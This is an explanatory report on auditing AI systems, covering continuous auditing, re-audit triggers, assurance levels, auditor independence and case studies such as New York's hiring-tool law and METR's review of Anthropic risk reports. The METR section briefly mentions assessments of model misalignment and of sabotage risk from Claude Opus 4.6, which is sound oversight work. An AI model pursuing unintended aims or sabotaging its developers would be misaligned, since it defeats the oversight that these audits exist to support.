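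AuditMAI is a plan for software that supports such audits. The auditor first chooses the questions and sets up record collection. The software then gathers the records automatically while the system runs and combines them for analysis, even if they come from different programs in different formats. Waltersdorfer and colleagues based the plan on a tool that extracts details from environmental permits and a platform for analysing health data. An auditor of the health platform, for example, could ask whether it had checked patients' consent. The researchers have built only part of AuditMAI and have not yet fully evaluated it.

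Minkkinen and colleagues focus more on how quickly the audit happens. They define continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system" that automatically checks an AI system against norms and standards. Financial auditing has had the concept since 1989, but they found few AI audit frameworks directly suitable for it. They left principles out of their definition because somebody has to turn a principle into a norm or standard before software can continuously check a system against it.

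By this definition, the lender's approval ratio is suitable for continuous auditing, but its file reviews aren't, because a person has to read each file. That isn't a reason to drop the reviews, which can catch errors that a comparison of approval rates would miss, such as an applicant's rent appearing twice. Minkkinen and colleagues expect automation to leave auditors more time for work that requires interpretation.

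### Telling users what the audit covered

Monitoring one use of a system won't detect a fault in another. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, suggests deploying a robot with a specification sheet. Human auditors would watch the robot do each task and mark each stretch of its behaviour as acceptable or not, and the sheet would show the share that passed for each task. In the paper's illustration, the robot scores 0.87, 0.52 and 0.67 on three tasks, with margins that show how much the auditors disagreed. Its owner could then decide not to use it for the second task.

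The lender's sheet could record that the auditors tested the score only for decisions on personal loans. The marketing department would then know that using the score for credit card offers required a new audit. But a sheet describes the system on the day of the audit, so it can't show whether the system has drifted since. A single pass rate also doesn't show how serious the failures were, since a robot that spills water and one that hits somebody could have the same rate.

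Bharadhwaj acknowledges that the full proposal isn't practical as described. The proposal also relies on people to supervise the robot's training and correct its goals, which could take hours or days. The sheet is the easiest part to adopt, and the lender could write one from its existing test results.

### When to audit again

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often reviews happen to how quickly each part of a company or system changes. Slow-changing parts such as governance and safety culture would get a thorough assessment once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would cover things that change constantly, such as a system's settings. They add that the level of risk and the assurance required should also affect the timing.

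For the lender, this might mean a full audit every year, a review whenever engineers retrain the model, and continuous alarms. The yearly audit would help catch problems that the alarms miss. For example, a fresh sample of 2,000 applications would probably reveal an error rate of 1.5%, which the betting test could fail to detect.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit certificates to lapse when the conditions they were based on change. Each certificate would list those conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would be downgraded automatically after a material change. The company would have to tell the auditor about planned changes. Malta's scheme already worked similarly in 2021, with a new audit after every material change and a renewal audit every two years that used data from the live system.

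Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certificate for an AI system. If every change counted, the lender would need a new audit after correcting a spelling mistake on its form, but counting only large changes would let its engineers avoid a new audit by making a large change in small steps.

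One test is to run the audited version and the new version on the same 2,000 applications. If only five decisions differ, the reviewers need to read only those five files to update the error count, because they have already judged the other decisions. They should compare each new version with the one the auditors approved, rather than with the previous update. Otherwise ten small updates could add up to a large change that nobody had reviewed. This comparison doesn't replace the yearly audit, because old applications can't reveal drift, and engineers may have fitted the new model to them.

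Another approach is to agree on the changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

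The lender's plan could let engineers retrain the model every three months on newer repayment records, provided each version meets all three criteria on fresh applications. Adding a new type of input, such as an applicant's social media posts, would require a new audit. Agreeing these rules in advance would settle many arguments about what counts as a material change before anyone had a stake in the answer. It wouldn't help with changes that nobody foresaw, or with a change in who applies.

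The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The Act also requires *post-market monitoring*. The provider of a high-risk system must plan how to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and correct a system that no longer complies. But the Act doesn't set a general threshold for how bad a result must be to trigger an alarm, so a provider could follow its monitoring plan and still argue for months about whether a bad result was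 serious enough to act on.

The lender doesn't have these duties yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027. The lender would still be wise to start monitoring on the day of release, since applicants need the protection just as much before the deadline.

### Whether monitoring by the lender is auditing

Mökander describes auditing in its broadest sense as an independent examination that leads to an opinion. By that standard, the lending department's chart of its own work isn't an audit. Foalem and colleagues distinguish continuous *monitoring*, which managers do to run the business, from continuous *auditing*, which an internal audit team does to check risks and controls. The same approval ratio could be part of either, depending on who calculates it and why.

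Minkkinen and colleagues think continuous auditing currently suits internal auditors best, because it requires constant access to the system. Brundage and colleagues don't count internal reviews as audits, and they want independent third parties to do the continuous parts of frontier AI audits too.

The lender can meet part of this demand by dividing the work. The lending department would run the system and respond to alarms. The auditors in the risk department would draw the samples, set the thresholds and keep a copy of the log that lending staff can't edit. They would report every alarm directly to the managers who can stop the system. If the head of lending could raise the threshold from 20 to 40 after a bad week, the arrangement would be ordinary management monitoring.

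An outside auditor could check this work in one visit a year by recalculating the scores from the original log and rereading some of the files. The lender could tamper with the log before the visit, so it should send a copy to the auditor or another outside party every month.

Mökander notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security. An alarm that has been silent for two years could have the same effect. The auditors should therefore test it occasionally without warning, by entering enough simulated errors to push the score past 20. This would show whether anybody notices and whether the loan officers can still take over.

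## What a finished audit is worth to outsiders

Suppose the lender adds the line "Our loan model has passed an independent audit" to its application form. An applicant can't see the files, the log or the alarm scores, so she has to decide how much to trust that sentence alone. A regulator, or a bank thinking of buying the lender's loans, can ask to see more of the evidence.

### What makes an audit worth believing

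The applicant would need to know the criteria, because the sentence would still be true if the auditors had tested only the approval ratio. She would also need to know that the auditors had enough access to test those criteria and nothing to lose by reporting a failure. The lender has to publish the result, with the figures and the version of the model. Failing the audit also has to have consequences, or the lender could release the system anyway.

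An audit can meet most of these conditions and still be worth little. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, gives an example. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment, which measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

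Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, in that nothing obliged the company to act on it. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, was harsh, but Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted.

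*Audit-washing* means using an audit to make a poor or unlawful system look credible, and it can be done without a false statement. For example, the lender could publish its correct approval ratio of 0.82 and error rate of 0.55%, but leave out that six of the 300 past borrowers it phoned had fallen behind on the rent to repay their loans. An applicant who could barely afford a loan would then feel safer taking one.

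### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, accountants' international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, defines two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the system meets the criteria." For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states a weaker conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the system doesn't meet the criteria."

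Suppose an outside reviewer checks the lender's final round of tests, in which the internal auditors read 2,000 files and reported 11 serious errors. If they missed another 20, the true rate is 1.55% and the system should have failed. A reviewer who rereads 60 of the other 1,989 files at random has only a 46% chance of finding any of the missed errors. She would have to reread about 275 to have a 95% chance. After 60 clean files, she could truthfully say that nothing had come to her attention, but that would give the applicant little assurance.

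"Audited" covers both cases, so the lender should state the level of assurance and the number of files. The European Commission's rules for platform audits require the higher level of assurance, and the AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier AI use a finer scale.

### When the auditee chooses and pays the auditor

The lender would choose its outside reviewer, pay her, and decide next year whether to hire her again. Some files are hard to judge, and even an honest reviewer who hopes to be rehired may decide those in the lender's favour. The lender could also ask several firms how they would define a serious error, then hire the one with the most lenient definition.

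Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, cites research that found false readings by both companies and their auditors. One of the cited works is a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants went on to pollute less.

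The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. An emissions reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a loan file. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement distorts results and that a regulator can reduce the distortion.

The mildest remedies let the audited company choose its auditor but restrict the relationship between them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor may still be tempted to please the platform to win next year's contract. A regulator could remove that temptation by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into. An assigned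 auditor might know less about lending than one the lender had picked, so the regulator would first need a list of competent firms. Brundage and colleagues would bar the audited company from funding the audit, but only at the top two of their four assurance levels.

### Five cases on the record

Real audits have met these conditions to very different degrees. One example below involves METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews AI companies' claims about their risks.

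| | When the audit happens | Who chooses the auditor | What outsiders can read | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York hiring tools** | Within the year before use, then yearly | The employer | A summary of the results | Nothing under the audit law itself |
| **DNA software** | Before use in real cases | The laboratory, which is meant to do the tests itself | The report, if the laboratory releases it | The laboratory may limit its use, or a judge may exclude the evidence |
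| **Dutch government algorithms** | During use | The national audit office, which does the work itself | A public report | Ministers answer to parliament |
| **Large platforms in the EU** | During use, every year | The platform | The report, minus confidential parts | The platform must respond, and the European Commission can investigate and fine it |
| **Anthropic's risk report** | After the company has started using the models | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR's review, minus redactions | Nothing binding |

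### New York City's hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion without an independent bias audit. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

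In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a determined job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tool. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 373 employers without an audit report hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, so it could apply to one employer but not to another that uses the same software. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said that the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law, a problem the researchers call *null compliance*.

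Employers also have a reason to hide a poor result, because a rejected candidate's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The two results differ partly because a single audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count the audit in the 53%.

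Many of the ratios were also uncertain, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

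A few audits used invented test data, so they couldn't have revealed anything about the tool in use. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real candidates, so some employer had already used the tool. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report.

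Holistic AI and BABL AI, the companies connected with two of the rival definitions of an audit, produced 20% and 16% of the reports. Wright and colleagues found that one Holistic AI audit, for the property company Lendlease, gave no ratios by race.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

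The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The law did create a market for auditors and a public record. It also led at least one employer to change its behaviour: the employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. It's unclear whether that helped candidates, because the law doesn't require employers to measure the bias of human recruiters.

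### DNA software that met its standard

A detailed standard doesn't guarantee a good audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines software that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, including mixtures from several people. The software calculates how much more probable the evidence is if a suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say that 91 American laboratories use it and that it has been used in over 690,000 cases worldwide.

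Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests, which are meant to establish what kinds of sample the software can handle. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

Jin and colleagues found five public test reports, dated 2016 to 2024 and all on STRmix. They compared each with the standard's requirements, reading unclear wording as leniently as possible, and found that all five complied. Yet no report used the failures found in testing to restrict the kinds of DNA sample on which the laboratory would use the software.

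The standard's wording allowed this, because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, for example, but not to say what level is acceptable. Maryland's state police laboratory reported that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests and concluded that it had performed "as expected", although the laboratory had never set an expected rate.

The tests also left out much of the analyst's role. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. In one set of tests at New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst wouldn't know in a real case. Some reports suggest that the software's developer carried out part of the testing.

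Five reports are a small sample, since roughly a hundred probably exist. Three of them are older than the standard and only one claims to follow it, so the study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of what it caused. The standard seems to have changed little. It advises laboratories to review their earlier tests and add to them where necessary, but none of the laboratories with older reports had added an updated one to the public collection. Meanwhile, in *U.S. v. Anderson*, a court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

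### The Dutch government's algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit avoids the payment problem, because the agencies it examines neither choose it nor pay it. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covered algorithms that agencies were already using. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had shortcomings that created risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over performance.

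According to the court, the minister responsible for digital policy took immediate action and promised to work with the agencies on the faults. No employer is known to have responded as clearly to a New York audit. It probably helped that the court's findings were public and specific.

The lesson didn't spread far through the rest of government. DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the Dutch privacy regulator's warning that agencies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated against citizens. Three months later, the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), agencies hadn't properly assessed about half of them for dangers, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. The nine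 audited systems may well have improved, but the audit office can't keep up with hundreds of systems by examining nine at a time.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits examine systems that are already deployed. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out each recommendation or justify doing something else. The platform must later publish the audit report and its response, but may remove confidential information.

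These rules come closer to the five conditions than New York's do, since they cover access and require a response, but the criteria are weaker. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites the Act as an example of a law that requires audits while what it means to audit an AI often remains vague. For instance, platforms must reduce serious risks to public debate and elections, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform has done enough.

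The audits produce written commitments, which outsiders can compare with the following year's report. But an opinion on whether a platform met its duties doesn't measure what its users saw or suffered, so even a full set of positive opinions wouldn't establish that the platforms had become safer.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own AI models and gives METR non-public material so that it can review them. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Few outsiders could check such a report themselves.

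METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though that doesn't mean the risk was high.

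METR used material that Anthropic hadn't published, so readers can't repeat the whole assessment. Redaction can also hide how serious a problem is. Suppose an auditor reported that withheld examples made a company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers couldn't judge how much weaker, and they wouldn't know about the difference at all if the auditor weren't free to report it.

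An auditor can help by stating whether redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four AI companies, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can then tell whether the public version is a fair guide to the full one without learning any secrets.

The May review came after Anthropic had begun using Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had no power to make the company withdraw the model. But METR expected Anthropic to update the public report afterwards. In March, METR had reviewed a separate February report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, received a revised version, and expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public version. A more accurate risk report is useful to outsiders, but it doesn't make the model safer.

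### The American laws of 2026

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires major frontier AI developers to undergo an independent outside audit every year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law has rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. Because the audit is annual, it need not come before a particular release, but developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model.

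California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as a framework for outside audits. SB 813 sets criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

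As these accounts describe them, the two California laws organise the auditing profession but do not require any company to have an audit. Illinois has created demand for auditors before there is an established profession to meet it. Virginia has gone less far, asking a state commission to recommend legislation on licensing auditors.

At the federal level there are only proposals so far. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys federal bills, executive actions, industry plans and state laws. Newsom has called for national rules, and OpenAI, which supported both California laws, has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The main federal guide to managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary.

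Supporters argue that outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these bills, also points to financial auditing, where a firm risks its reputation on every audit it signs. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the argument, because the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

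One opponent, the trade association Business Software Alliance, says California is creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards are still developing. Companies might then need a different audit for each state. This worry is reasonable, but a common standard could take years, and the DNA study shows that even a national standard can be too vague to help.

The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the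 development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

The same article discusses a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Requiring auditors to disclose when a redaction affects their conclusions, as METR did, would partly answer Edwards's objection.

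Employers in New York could find firms to do the audits, so more auditors wouldn't have solved the problems there. Employers could also decide that the law didn't cover them, and a poor result had no direct consequence. A register of auditors can exclude incompetent ones, but it can't set a pass mark or make employers publish their results.

### Compliance and harm

Most of this record concerns compliance, such as how many employers posted an audit, whether laboratories met a standard and how many algorithms lacked basic controls. There is much less evidence of how many people the audits protected. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor, because nobody knows which employers use the tools the law covers.

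The Gujarat experiment did measure harm, and factories polluted less where auditors had better incentives. The random workplace inspections in the United States also reduced injuries. Both results are encouraging, but factories and building sites are unlike algorithms, and inspectors there could use existing measures of harm. For hiring, people would first have to agree on how to identify a candidate whom a tool had wrongly rejected.

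The lack of evidence that audits work doesn't show that they fail. An audit before deployment works by preventing errors, and a company that fixes a fault before release has little reason to advertise it. The public then sees only the final pass, which looks the same whether the auditors found ten faults or none.

The lender could easily publish more than that. Its first round of tests found serious errors in 2.3% of decisions, and its last found them in 0.55%, or about 175 fewer per 10,000 applications. If the lender published both figures, along with the number of files tested in each round, and had an outside reviewer check them, an applicant could see what the audit had achieved. The loan officers' error rate would be just as useful, because an applicant who would otherwise have dealt with an officer is better off only if the model makes fewer mistakes than officers do.

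A regulator could test whether audits themselves reduce harm by choosing at random which lenders get an outside audit first, then comparing how many loan refusals each group later overturns and how many of its borrowers fall into arrears. It would need the same data from the lenders still waiting for an audit, but most audit laws require no data from companies that haven't had one.
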